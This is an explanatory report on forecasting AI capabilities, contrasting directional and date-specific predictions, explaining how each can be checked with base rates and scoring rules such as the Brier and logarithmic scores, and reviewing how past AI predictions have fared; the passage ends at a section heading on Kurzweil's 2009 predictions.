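# Directional and date-specific forecasts of AI capabilities: how each can be checked and how each has fared

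## Predicting where AI is heading and predicting when

People have been forecasting the progress of artificial intelligence (AI) since the 1950s, when researchers first tried to make computers do tasks that people do by thinking. The forecasts are of two broad kinds. A directional forecast is a claim about which way AI will develop, or what will eventually be possible, with no date attached. A date-specific forecast ties an event or level of performance to a stated date, or gives probabilities for a range of dates. Forecasters often make both at once, and either can come true without the other.

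In November 1957, the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell made both kinds of forecast in a banquet address to operations researchers, which they published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). They said the abilities of thinking machines would grow rapidly until, "in a visible future", the machines could handle the same range of problems as the human mind. They also made four predictions with a date, the first being that a digital computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing. Chess programs did keep improving, so the forecast was right about the direction for chess. But a computer did not overtake the best human player until 1997, thirty years after the predicted date, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov over six games (Conversable Economist blog, 2020).

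Simon seems to have cared more about the direction than the date. When a computer scientist emailed him to ask for the source of the chess prediction, Simon called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and added that he would make them again in the same position (Rapaport and Simon, 1998). Anyone who had planned around the 1967 date would find it hard to agree.

Forecasts of a date can also succeed where a forecast of direction fails, as happened with chess. In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter speculated, without giving a date, that no program built only for chess would ever beat everyone. Programs that could do it would have general intelligence, and might be bored with chess and prefer to talk about poetry. Other people predicted when a computer would win but not what sort of program it would be. The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted in 1990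 that the world champion would be a computer by the end of the decade. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in the first edition of their AI textbook, extended the trend in the best chess programs' ratings since 1965 and arrived at 1997, a forecast that Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, cite as a rare success. Both forecasts were right, since Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997. Hofstadter was wrong, because Deep Blue was built only for chess. As Davis pointed out in his *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, it could not have answered the question "What is checkmate?", let alone discussed poetry.

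The technology forecaster Paul Saffo warns against the first of these mistakes: "Never mistake a clear view for a short distance" (Long Now Foundation, 2008). He reasons that new technologies start slowly and then take off, while people expect steady progress, so they overestimate what will change soon and underestimate what will change later.

### Claims without a date

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) count as a prediction anything that narrows down what one expects of the future. This includes claims that don't have the form "at date X, Y will happen", and so a good deal of writing about AI that mentions no year. Such claims come in at least five kinds.

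Simon's "visible future" remark is a claim of *eventual arrival*, meaning that machines will do this some day. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed the history of AI forecasts for a philanthropic funder, notes that the remark came with no explicit timeline, although the ten-year predictions in the same talk make it sound like a matter of decades. People make such claims to show that a goal is reachable and worth working on. Simon and Newell pointed to programs that already proved theorems and played checkers, and reasoned about what the same methods might do in general. One can't derive a date from that sort of argument because it includes no rate of progress.

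*Impossibility* claims have no date for a different reason. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that AI is impossible because any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic has a true sentence it cannot prove, its Gödel sentence, which Lucas thought a human can see is true. If the argument works, it applies to every future machine. Armstrong and Sotala suggest extracting a milder, checkable claim that self-reference will cause problems for advanced AI and programmers will have to deal with them.

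A *trend* claim is a forecast that some quantity will keep rising or falling, such as "Larger models will keep making fewer mistakes." Trend claims appeal partly because the forecaster does not have to know why the trend holds. Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, began as a curve that happened to fit the past. Chip makers later planned around it together, and by Gordon Moore's own account it became more or less self-fulfilling, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND. A forecaster can turn a trend into a date by adding a rate and a threshold, as Russell and Norvig did with chess ratings.

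Other forecasts are about the *order of events*. Hofstadter predicted that general intelligence would come before unbeatable chess. In 2012, the physicist David Deutsch claimed that nobody will build an AI without first reaching a fundamentally new understanding of epistemology, the theory of knowledge. The order matters to anyone who wants a warning or has to decide what to work on first. According to a history that Muehlhauser quotes, the first AI researchers believed that whoever understood the essence of great chess would have reached the core of human intellect. On that view, a champion chess program would have been a sign that human-level AI was close, but Deep Blue was not such a sign.

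Finally, a *conditional* claim has the form "if A, then B". The forecaster claims to know how A leads to B but does not predict that A will happen. The economist Robin Hanson argued in 1994 that mass unemployment will follow if machines ever match human abilities and cost little to duplicate and operate. "If computing power grows tenfold, error rates will fall by a given amount" has the same form. Sarma and colleagues want officials to receive more conditional forecasts, because officials cannot tell from a bare 20% chance of some event whether a given policy would change that chance.

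### Claims with a date

People who have to commit money or time usually want a date. Computing infrastructure takes years to buy and build. Sarma and colleagues note that a government that wants more retraining places ready before a wave of job losses needs years of legislative and administrative work first. AI safety researchers could also set their priorities better if they knew roughly how long they had, according to Gruetzemacher and colleagues. Skill at testing AI systems is worth having whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or in 2050, but aggressive near-term safety requirements make sense mainly if it is coming soon. An optimistic forecast can also draw funding and talent into the field, which gives anyone raising money a reason to name an early year.

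The simplest dated claim is the *deadline*, a prediction that something will happen by year T. Early arrival satisfies it, so the exact wording matters. In early 1993, Kurzweil described his chess prediction as "by the end of the decade". By the time of the *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), he remembered having calculated 1998 and judged himself one year too conservative. A computer champion in 1997 meets the deadline but misses 1998 by a year.

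A *no-earlier-than* claim is a prediction that something will not happen before year T. Sceptics make most of these, often in reply to somebody else's deadline. At a press conference in January 1988, someone asked Kasparov whether a computer would defeat a grandmaster before 2000. "No way," he said, according to Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues (1990), who were building chess machines at the time. Kasparov, himself a grandmaster, lost to Deep Blue more than two years before 2000. The roboticist Rodney Brooks published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 because of the "immense amount of hype" he saw about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, as he explains in *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01* (Brooks, 2021). He labelled his predictions "NET" for no earlier than, "BY" for a deadline, and "NIML" for "not in my lifetime", which he defines as not until after 2049. Some have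 both a NET and a BY date, which together form a window.

A *probability spread* assigns probabilities across a range of years instead of naming one. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 and reported a 10% chance by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047, that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, assuming science continues without major disruption. Half of the respondents were asked for the probability by certain fixed years, and the other half for the years at which they would put the probability at 10%, 50% and 90%. A spread suits people who have a view on timing but are unsure of the exact year, and planners can use it to prepare for early arrival as well as for dates near the middle of the range. A spread can also be too wide to be useful. In 1977 John McCarthy, another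 founder of the field, said that the conceptual breakthroughs AI needed would take "five to 500 years", which for most purposes claims only that they will arrive eventually.

### What forecasters predict, and how anyone can tell

Forecasters may predict when an AI system will first do a described task, called a *milestone*. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a survey of machine-learning researchers on when each of 32 milestones would become feasible. Forecasters may also predict the score AI systems will get on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of test problems such as MMLU, which tests knowledge across 57 subjects.

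Both need *resolution criteria*, the written rules that decide whether a forecast came true. A good specimen comes from a bet about the Turing test, in which judges chat by text with people and with a computer and try to tell which is which. Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass by the end of 2029. Kurzweil has the deadline claim. Kapor wins if no computer has passed by then, so his side amounts to a no-earlier-than claim. Alan Turing had left most of the details open, and Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, filled them in:

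- Three judges each interview one computer and three humans, for two hours apiece, which makes 24 hours of interviews.
- The computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human.
- The judges also rank all four candidates from least to most human. The computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people.
- A committee of three settles the remaining details. Each bettor has a seat, and together they choose the third member.

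The rules even define "human" as a person without machine or genetic enhancement by the standards of 2001. Without such rules, both men could claim to have won. The rules also let other people forecast the same event. Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, put the bet to Metaculus, a website that pools its users' probability estimates, and in October 2025 the pooled estimate was 85%. Marcus and Wadhwa (2022) also listed concrete tests when they offered Elon Musk a bet on AI. One was to convert arbitrary mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form a computer can verify. Another was a programming test that ruled out code assembled from existing libraries.

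Forecasts that can be checked usually cover less than what people care about. Much of the argument is over artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. That is too vague to settle a bet, so forecasting platforms use narrower definitions. Sarma and colleagues think this probably makes the platforms' dates earlier than those from surveys with broader definitions. Still, a vague target is worse than a narrow one. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) argues that a date is meaningful only if the target can be checked and the measurements leading up to it are comparable.

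A *median forecast* is either the middle answer of a group or the date by which one forecaster gives a 50% chance. The survey's 2047 is closest to the second. Grace and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and found the year at which the average reached 50%. A forecaster with that median thinks a later date is as likely as an earlier one, which is lost when newspapers report that "experts expect human-level AI in 2047". A *superforecaster* is someone with a measured record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments. Most AI researchers have no such record, though they know the technology and most superforecasters do not. Sarma and colleagues find no empirical basis for deciding which group's view of AGI should count for more.

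### A capability existing and a capability in use

Many forecasts of AI dates that seem to conflict are about different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three such events. First, a system with some ability exists, probably inside the company that made it. Then products and workplaces come to rely on that ability. Finally, the effects show up in productivity, jobs or national security. A computer scientist who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts "no major labor impact until 2045" could therefore both be right.

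People disagree about how long the gaps last. American factories adopted electric power two to four decades before the gains appeared across the sector. Software can spread much faster. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, released in 2022, had 100 million users within two months. Law, regulation or company strategy can also delay public access to a working system.

Grace and colleagues told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". For individual tasks, they defined "feasible" to mean that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. Even so, they suspect that some people answered a question about automating all occupations as if it were about adoption. The two are easy to confuse because "AI will replace truck drivers" could mean that a truck can drive itself or that haulage firms have stopped hiring drivers, and these might happen decades apart.

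### Which forecasts, judged when

The forecasts in the following sections date mainly from 2010 to 2022, long enough ago that many of their dates have passed but recent enough that they often concern the kind of AI that exists now. The report includes later forecasts where they show what forecasters learned. It judges all of them as of December 2026, whether they came from optimists, sceptics or people who declined to give a date. Some will still be open then. The bet between Kurzweil and Kapor will have three years left. Brooks's 2026 update still had six predictions about self-driving cars with dates from 2031 to 2045, and three more marked "not in my lifetime".

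## How each kind of forecast can be checked

A great novel written by a machine would confirm the forecast that a machine will eventually write one, but nothing could refute that forecast, because it sets no deadline. The same novel would refute the forecast that no machine will ever write one. That forecast can never be confirmed, because a machine might still write one later.

The philosopher Karl Popper made the general point in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934). A single black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, but verifying it would require seeing every swan. The claim that a black swan exists is verified by one sighting and could be refuted only by checking every swan. A forecast that something will never happen is like the first claim because it covers every future year, while "eventually" is like the second because it needs only one year in which the thing happens.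 Popper called a theory scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it. By that standard, Lucas's claim that AI is impossible is a better forecast than Simon's "visible future", since one machine could prove Lucas wrong, though this doesn't make Lucas more likely to be right.

A forecast with a date can be settled by the time that date arrives. If someone predicts that a machine will write a great novel by 2040, the forecast is confirmed as soon as a machine does so, and refuted if none has by the end of 2040. A forecast that something will happen no earlier than a given date is refuted if it happens sooner, and can be confirmed only when the date arrives. In the bet between Kurzweil and Kapor over the Turing test, Kurzweil wins if a computer passes at any time before the end of 2029, so Kapor can't win until then.

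Forecasts about the order of events need no date, because whichever event comes first settles them. Hofstadter's claim that general intelligence would arrive before unbeatable chess failed in 1997. A conditional forecast can't be checked until its condition comes true. Hanson's forecast of mass unemployment assumes a kind of AI that no one has built yet, so current unemployment figures don't count for or against it.

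Trend claims are harder to check. "Every larger model will make fewer mistakes than the last" can fail at the next model, but "Larger models will keep getting better" usually allows for some disappointing models along the way. A flat result can't refute this looser claim, and a run of good results can't conclusively confirm it, because a still larger model might break the pattern.

A single event can't refute a stated probability either, unless the probability was 0% or 100%. The researchers in the 2023 survey gave a 10% chance that machines would outdo people at every task by 2027. If that happens, the forecast could still have been sound, because events given a 10% chance should happen about one time in ten. Forecasts like this are checked by scoring them against outcomes, preferably over many forecasts.

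### Forecasts that would have come true anyway

Some claims are easy to check and come true almost regardless of who makes them. The best score that any AI system has reached on a benchmark is a record, so the claim that it will not fall is true by definition. It is also nearly certain to rise as long as many well-funded groups are trying to raise it and the benchmark still has room for improvement.

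The *base rate* of a claim is how often a claim of that kind comes true anyway, without any skill on the forecaster's part. It gives a simple measure of how much a true forecast told its audience:

information in bits = −log₂(base rate)

A correct forecast can be scored in bits according to how unlikely it was, with one bit for calling a fair coin toss. A claim with a 98% base rate scores 0.03 bits when it comes true, and a claim with a 10% base rate scores 3.3 bits. Someone who correctly predicts a rise every year for ten years, at 98% a year, scores 0.29 bits in total if the years are independent, less than a third of the score for one coin toss. If a forecast misses its deadline but is "directionally right", the credit it deserves for the direction depends on how likely that direction was anyway.

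The measure gives credit for hits but doesn't penalize misses, so a person who makes ten bold claims, each with a 10% base rate, can expect to collect 3.3 bits by luck alone. It also requires a base rate, which is easy to find for records. For a claim like "a robot will cook dinner in an unfamiliar kitchen by 2030", people can reasonably disagree about which past claims are similar, and they will then disagree about the credit too.

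Weather forecasters encountered the base-rate problem in 1884. That spring John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, forecast tornadoes for 18 districts of the central and eastern United States, usually for eight-hour periods. He published success rates above 95%. G. K. Gilbert replied two months later, as Murphy (1996) recounts in *The Finley Affair*. He pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" on all 2,803 occasions would have been right 98.2% of the time, while Finley's overall figure was 96.6%.

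| | Tornado seen | No tornado seen |
|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 |
| Finley forecast none | 23 | 2,680 |

Finley got a lower percentage of forecasts right than he would have by never forecasting a tornado, but he did have skill. His 100 tornado warnings hit 28 tornadoes. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from an Australian weather research centre, points out that the same number of warnings issued at random would have hit only about two. Each of Finley's hits was worth 5.8 bits, against 0.03 bits for each correct "no tornado".

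Critics soon proposed ways to correct for chance. Gilbert subtracted the hits expected by chance and gave Finley a score of 0.22, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The philosopher C. S. Peirce took the share of tornadoes that Finley had predicted, 28 of 51, and subtracted the share of periods without tornadoes in which he had predicted one, 72 of 2,752, to get 0.52. Both men found that Finley had skill, but they disagreed on how much. According to Murphy, both measures are still widely used.

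### Testing skill at calling the direction

Economists have the same trouble judging people who predict the stock market, because share prices rise more often than they fall. Henriksson and Merton (1981), in *On Market Timing and Investment Performance. II*, considered forecasters who say only whether shares will beat a riskless investment over the next period. They looked separately at the fraction of forecasts that are correct in periods when shares don't beat that investment (p₁) and in periods when they do (p₂). The forecasts are worthless when p₁ + p₂ = 1.

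A forecaster who always says "up" has p₂ = 1 and p₁ = 0, which add up to 1. Henriksson and Merton compare such a forecaster to a stopped clock. If shares outperform 70% of the time, the forecaster is right 70% of the time, but the advice has no value. A perfect forecaster has a sum of 2. One who is always wrong has a sum of 0, but is just as useful to anyone who knows to do the opposite.

A forecaster can even be valuable while being wrong more often than right. Suppose the market rises in nine years out of ten, and someone calls every fall correctly but only 40% of the rises. They are right just 46% of the time. But p₁ + p₂ is 1.4, and whenever they say "up", the market goes up. (Peirce's tornado measure from 1884 is this same sum minus 1.)

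Henriksson and Merton test whether a result could be luck by calculating how often random guessing would match the forecaster's hits, given the same number of rises, falls and "fall" forecasts. If a series rises in 18 years out of 20 and a forecaster says "fall" twice, there are 190 ways to pick the two years, and only one picks both falls. Random guessing therefore has about a 0.5% chance of getting both right and a 19% chance of getting at least one right. The 18 "rise" forecasts add no evidence beyond those two "fall" forecasts.

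A later test starts from the overall percentage of correct forecasts. Pesaran and Timmermann (1992), in *A Simple Nonparametric Test of Predictive Performance*, compare it with the percentage one would expect if the forecasts had nothing to do with the outcomes. If Px is the share of the time that the forecaster says "rise", and Py is the share of the time that the series does rise, the expected agreement is

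P* = PxPy + (1 − Px)(1 − Py)

The first term is the chance that the forecast and the outcome are both "rise", and the second is the chance that they are both "fall". If a series rises 90% of the time and the forecaster says "rise" 95% of the time, P* is 0.855 + 0.005, or 0.86, so being right 86% of the time is no better than chance.

The test divides the gap between the actual success rate P and P* by a measure of how much that gap varies by luck. The documentation for statsmodels, a free statistics library, gives the formula for n forecasts:

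S = (P − P*) / √(V − W)

V = P*(1 − P*) / n

W = [(2Py − 1)²Px(1 − Px) + (2Px − 1)²Py(1 − Py)] / n

With enough forecasts and no skill, S follows a normal curve, so a value above about 1.64 should occur by luck only 5% of the time. Suppose the forecaster above makes 100 forecasts, says "fall" five times and is right twice. That gives 89 correct forecasts and an S of 2.3. The chance of doing that well by luck is roughly 1% under the normal curve, but nearly 8% under Henriksson and Merton's exact count. They warned that a normal curve can fit badly when rises and falls are very unequal in number, even in quite large samples. Most measures of AI progress have this imbalance, so the exact count is safer.

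The formula fails if the forecaster says "rise" every time, or if the series always rises. Real Statistics' *Pesaran-Timmermann Test*, a guide for Excel users, notes that S is then undefined, because the formula gives zero divided by zero. "The best score will go up", repeated every year, is such a forecast, and no amount of data will show whether the forecaster has any skill. A claim that could go either way, such as "the score will rise by more this year than last year", could be tested.

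It is still easy to make the mistake of judging directional accuracy against a coin toss. Cheung (2026), in *When Directional Accuracy Lies*, adapted a pretrained forecasting model to share prices, and an early version seemed to predict the direction correctly about 80% of the time. That result covered only about 45 periods and looked impressive only in comparison with a coin toss. When Cheung recreated the conditions with many more companies, over periods of 128 trading days, the model was right 62.6% of the time, while always predicting "up" was right 70.4% of the time. Cheung doesn't claim that the model is reliably worse than this simple rule over such long periods, because there were too few cases in which only one of them was right.

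Direction still matters for some decisions. The Economics Network's *Directional Forecasting, Forecasting Accuracy and Making Profits* gives the example of a quantity that rises by 0.5 every period. One forecaster predicts a fall of 0.5, which is off by 1, and another predicts a rise of 100.5, which is off by 100. An investor choosing only between buying and selling should use the second forecast, because it has the right direction. Either forecast would mislead someone deciding how many power stations to build for AI data centres, because that decision depends on the size of the change.

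### Scoring stated probabilities

The simplest way to score a probability forecast is to count it as right if it fell on the correct side of 50%. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) points out that this gives every forecast on the same side the same score, so a forecast of 51% does as well as one of 99%.

Another scheme, which pays forecasters the probability they gave to whatever happened, rewards them for exaggerating. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the example of a weather forecaster who believes that tomorrow has a 70% chance of being sunny, a 20% chance of being cloudy and a 10% chance of being rainy. If she reports those numbers, her expected payment is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.54, but if she claims to be certain of sun, it rises to 0.70.

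Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau wanted a score that nobody could improve by "playing the system", and proposed one in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, which Brier published in 1950. For an event that either happens or does not, the *Brier score* is

(p − y)²

where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. (Brier's own version adds up the squared gaps for both outcomes, so it runs from 0 to 2.) Over many forecasts, one takes the average.

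To see why this rewards honesty, suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability q but announces p. Their expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster can't change the second term, which reflects how uncertain the event is. The first term is smallest when p equals q, so forecasters expect the best score when they announce the probability they believe. Someone who believes 70% expects a score of 0.21 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%. This result depends on squaring the gap between p and y. If the penalty were the gap itself, the same person would expect 0.42 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%.

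Statisticians call a score with this property *strictly proper*. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) credits the AI pioneer John McCarthy with first stating the general condition clearly, in 1956.

The other common proper score is the *logarithmic score*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. With logarithms to base 2, the score is in bits, and lower is again better. A forecaster who said 50% scores 1 bit either way. One who said 99% scores 0.01 bits if the event happens and 6.6 bits if it does not. One who said 100% and was wrong gets an infinite score, which no later success can offset. The information measure for yes-or-no claims is a special case. It is how many bits better a forecaster who was certain and right scores than one who quoted the base rate.

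The Brier and logarithmic scores can rank the same forecasters differently. Suppose Ann gives each of ten events a 99% chance, Ben gives each a 70% chance, and nine of them happen. Ann has the better Brier score, 0.10 to Ben's 0.13. Ben has the better logarithmic score, 0.64 bits to Ann's 0.68, because the logarithmic score heavily penalizes Ann's one confident mistake. Waghmare and Ziegel note that the scores can keep disagreeing about imperfect forecasters however much data one collects, so whoever runs a contest has to decide which mistakes matter most. They mention two large public forecasting sites, Good Judgment Open, which uses the Brier score, and Metaculus, which uses the logarithmic score.

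A score is also hard to interpret without a base rate to compare it with. Brier gave the example of ten actual rain forecasts. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and the forecaster scored 0.095 on the 0-to-1 scale. A forecaster who couldn't tell one day from another and said 30% every time would have scored 0.21. Brier thought that forecasters with no skill should quote the usual frequency in this way. He wrote that a forecaster who put down only zeros and ones without the ability to justify them was "fooling nobody but himself".

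A forecast of a date can be checked the same way once it is split into checkpoints. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 10% chance by year 5, a 50% chance by year 10 and a 90% chance by year 20, and an AI system reaches it in year 7.

| Checkpoint | Stated probability | Reached by then? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 5 | 10% | No | 0.01 |
| Year 10 | 50% | Yes | 0.25 |
| Year 20 | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |

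The mean is 0.09. A forecaster who said 50% at every checkpoint would have scored 0.25, and one who was certain that the milestone would come between years 5 and 10 would have scored a perfect 0. But if the milestone had come in year 12, the forecaster who was certain would have scored 0.33, while the original, more cautious forecast would still have scored 0.09.

The cautious forecaster scores 0.09 for any arrival between years 5 and 20, because a 50% forecast scores 0.25 at the middle checkpoint whether or not the capability has arrived by then. Three checkpoints are too few to distinguish year 7 from year 19. Waghmare and Ziegel describe a score that avoids this problem, the *continuous ranked probability score*, which adds up the Brier score over every possible threshold. For dates, the thresholds are every moment on the calendar, and the result is in years. If the forecaster's probability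 climbs in straight lines from 0% at the start, through the three stated points, to 100% in year 30, the score is about 2.3 years for an arrival in year 7 and 4.8 years for one in year 19. For someone who names a single year, the score is the number of years by which they miss, so a prediction of year 10 would score 3 for the year 7 arrival and 9 for the year 19 arrival.

Under any score, all the checkpoints for a milestone depend on a single arrival date, so a good result on one milestone is weak evidence of skill, even if it fills three rows of a table.

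### What can spoil a check

Vague wording is the most familiar problem. Popper complained that Alfred Adler's psychology could explain any case because it ruled nothing out, and a forecast that AI will be "transformative" is hard to check for much the same reason. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that most past AI forecasts may have done badly partly because they were about machine intelligence in general, which had no agreed measure comparable to chess ratings.

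A forecaster can also reinterpret a forecast after the outcome is known. Finley forecast only whether conditions were "favorable" or "unfavorable" for a tornado. He chose the stricter reading and counted a "favorable" forecast as wrong if nobody saw a funnel cloud, which added 72 errors to his record. A less scrupulous forecaster could have claimed that the conditions had been favourable all along. Forecasters can also change a prediction's meaning without dishonesty by misremembering it, as Kurzweil did with his chess prediction. Writing down the resolution criteria beforehand and letting someone else apply them prevents both problems.

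Even when a forecast has clear criteria, someone has to observe the result. Finley had reports from more than 800 stations but thought that was too few stations to cover the territory, so some of the forecasts counted as false alarms may have been followed by tornadoes that nobody reported. AI companies often have systems that outsiders have not seen, so a forecast that no system will do some task before 2027 could look correct when 2027 begins and later turn out to have been wrong.

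Checking forecasts before a milestone arrives can make forecasters as a group look far too optimistic, because the only deadlines that have passed are the ones that were too early. Suppose nine forecasters predict the same milestone by 2020, 2025, 2030 and so on up to 2060, and it arrives in 2040, exactly when the middle forecaster said. Anyone who checks in 2036 will find that four deadlines have passed and all four forecasts were wrong, but the other five forecasts all come true in 2040. Claims that the milestone will arrive no earlier than a given date can look too accurate for the same reason. Each one whose date passes before the milestone arrives is correct, so sceptics have a perfect record until it arrives and the remaining claims all fail.

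It helps to ask all forecasters for probabilities by the same dates and to report unresolved forecasts alongside resolved ones. The experts Gruetzemacher and colleagues consulted put validating partly unresolved forecasts among the field's highest priorities.

Finally, people remember correct predictions more than wrong ones. If forty people each name a different year in the next forty, and the event happens in that time, one of them will have named the right year, and people will keep quoting that prediction after they have forgotten the rest. Cheung's share data have a similar flaw, which Cheung acknowledges. They cover only companies in the index today, so they leave out those that did badly and dropped out, and "always up" looks better than it would have looked to an investor at the time. A record of only the predictions people still quote also leaves out failures. A fairer record would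 include every prediction from a book, survey or contest that was chosen before anyone checked the results.

### Making a directional claim testable

Adding a threshold and a time window usually makes a directional forecast testable without requiring an exact date. For example, if the best score on a benchmark is 40%, "AI will get better at this benchmark" could become "the best score will be at least 60% by the end of next year". If scores on similar benchmarks have gained 20 points in a year about one time in ten, the new forecast provides 3.3 bits of information if correct, while the original provides almost none. For forecasts of a whole curve, dividing the actual speed of progress by the predicted speed also gives a pace multiplier.

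A correct forecast is also more informative when its window is narrower. If a milestone is certain to arrive in the next forty years and equally likely in each year, predicting that it will arrive "within forty years" provides no information. Naming the right five-year window provides 3 bits, and naming the right year provides 5.3.

Comparing a forecast with a rival's avoids having to agree on a base rate. If one person gives the 60% score an 80% chance and another gives it a 20% chance, one of them will end up 2 bits ahead on the logarithmic score, whatever the outcome. The rival has to believe their own forecast, because plenty of forecasters have beaten an imaginary opponent who thinks that progress is about to stop.

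For people who decline to give dates, the best option may be to predict an order. Two events can happen in two orders, so a correct prediction gives 1 bit of information if both orders seemed equally likely. Five events can happen in 120 orders, and getting all five right gives 6.9 bits, more than naming the right year out of forty. A five-event forecast can't be confirmed until four of the events have happened, though a single event out of place can refute it sooner. The order also has to be in real doubt. "A computer will beat a strong club player before it beats the world champion" would have given very little information.

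## What reviewers in the 2010s found in older predictions

By the 2010s there were sixty years of AI predictions to look back on. Armstrong and Sotala worked from a database of 257 of them, which two researchers had gathered from the literature for the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They sorted AI predictions into four types:

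- *Timelines and outcomes* give a date for an event, as in "An AI will pass the Turing test by 2000".
- *Scenarios* are conditional claims, like Hanson's about mass unemployment.
- *Plans* are claims that some method will work if anyone tries it, such as building an AI by scanning a human brain and simulating the scan.
- *Issues and metastatements* are claims about obstacles or about the whole field, including Lucas's and Deutsch's.

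Only 95 of the 257 predictions gave a date for human-level AI, which Armstrong and Sotala defined as a machine with cognitive abilities comparable to a person's. They analysed those 95 and left the other types for later papers.

To compare the dates, Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year. He used the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, and the year with a 50% chance if the forecaster named one. This took some guesswork. In the notes to *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a corrected version of the data, the research group AI Impacts points out that "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" could be assigned dates 50 years apart, though people probably mean much the same thing by both.

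The predicted dates varied widely, and experts often differed by fifty years. The most common prediction was that human-level AI was about twenty years away. Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala attributed to experts, 21 put it 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 from non-experts. One explanation is that twenty years is soon enough to make a forecaster's work seem relevant, but far enough off that nobody will prove the forecaster wrong in mid-career. Another theory, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying, found little support in the data. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of those fell within five years of the expected death.

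Fifteen of the predictions had failed by 2012, and their dates had also clustered around twenty years after the predictions were made. Armstrong and Sotala suspected that the newer predictions suffered from the same errors. The failures alone are weak evidence of that, since only the predictions with the earliest dates could have failed by then. The median of the 95 predicted dates was 2030, so at least half of them are still in the future as of December 2026.

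Armstrong and Sotala also had a theoretical reason to expect poor forecasts. Experts do best at repetitive tasks with quick feedback, but someone who predicts human-level AI may wait decades for feedback. If AI needs new insights as well as hard work, its arrival is even harder to date. They compared this to predicting when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, a 19th-century conjecture about prime numbers, and noted that mathematicians rarely try to make such predictions. They guessed from the conjecture's age that a solution was probably not close. An AI-assisted proof arrived in November 2026, fourteen years after their paper.

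### A misread column

The paper's most striking conclusion was that experts' dates looked just like non-experts'. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) repeated this conclusion. Two years later Katja Grace, who also led the large surveys of AI researchers, showed that the result came from a spreadsheet error.

Grace (2016) explained in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that Armstrong and Sotala had confused predictions based on "expert authority" with predictions made by experts. The public data recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority rather than, say, a model or an argument, but not whether the person making it was an expert. An AI researcher who gave reasons could therefore count as a non-expert, and a layman who relied on what researchers thought could count as an expert. Five people, including Brooks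 and Kurzweil, were in both groups.

Sotala (2016) admitted the mistake in a post of the same title, and added that sharing the data had allowed Grace to find it. He argued that the broader conclusion, that experts are bad at predicting when AI will arrive, still stood because it also rested on the failed predictions, the psychology of expertise and the disagreement among experts. The disagreement is probably the best evidence of the three, because experts whose predicted dates are fifty years apart can't all be nearly right.

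Sorting the forecasters by what they actually work on does reveal differences. AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey results and other unsuitable entries, added a few missing predictions, and ended up with 65. These are the medians for predictions made since 2000:

| Group | Predictions | Median year for human-level AI |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
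| Futurists | 6 | 2030 |
| Others | 6 | 2101 |

The 18-year gap between the predictions of AGI researchers and those of other AI researchers may have more to do with who chooses to work on AGI than with what either group knows, and it does not show which group is more accurate. The corrected data still partly support the claim that researchers tend to predict AI in about twenty years. When Armstrong regrouped the data for Grace's post, 54% of the AGI researchers' predictions were 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of the other AI researchers' predictions.

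People who publicly predict a date may also differ from their peers. AI Impacts compared their predictions with seven surveys of similar people, and about half of the surveys gave dates 7 to 23 years later. One would expect this if people with exciting opinions are more eager to publish them.

Expertise may not make forecasts much more accurate. Armstrong and colleagues thought that the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, in which the founders of AI set out their plans, would have seemed the most reliable forecast at the time. It was very inaccurate, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outside critic of the field, came much closer.

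### Kurzweil's 2009, graded four times

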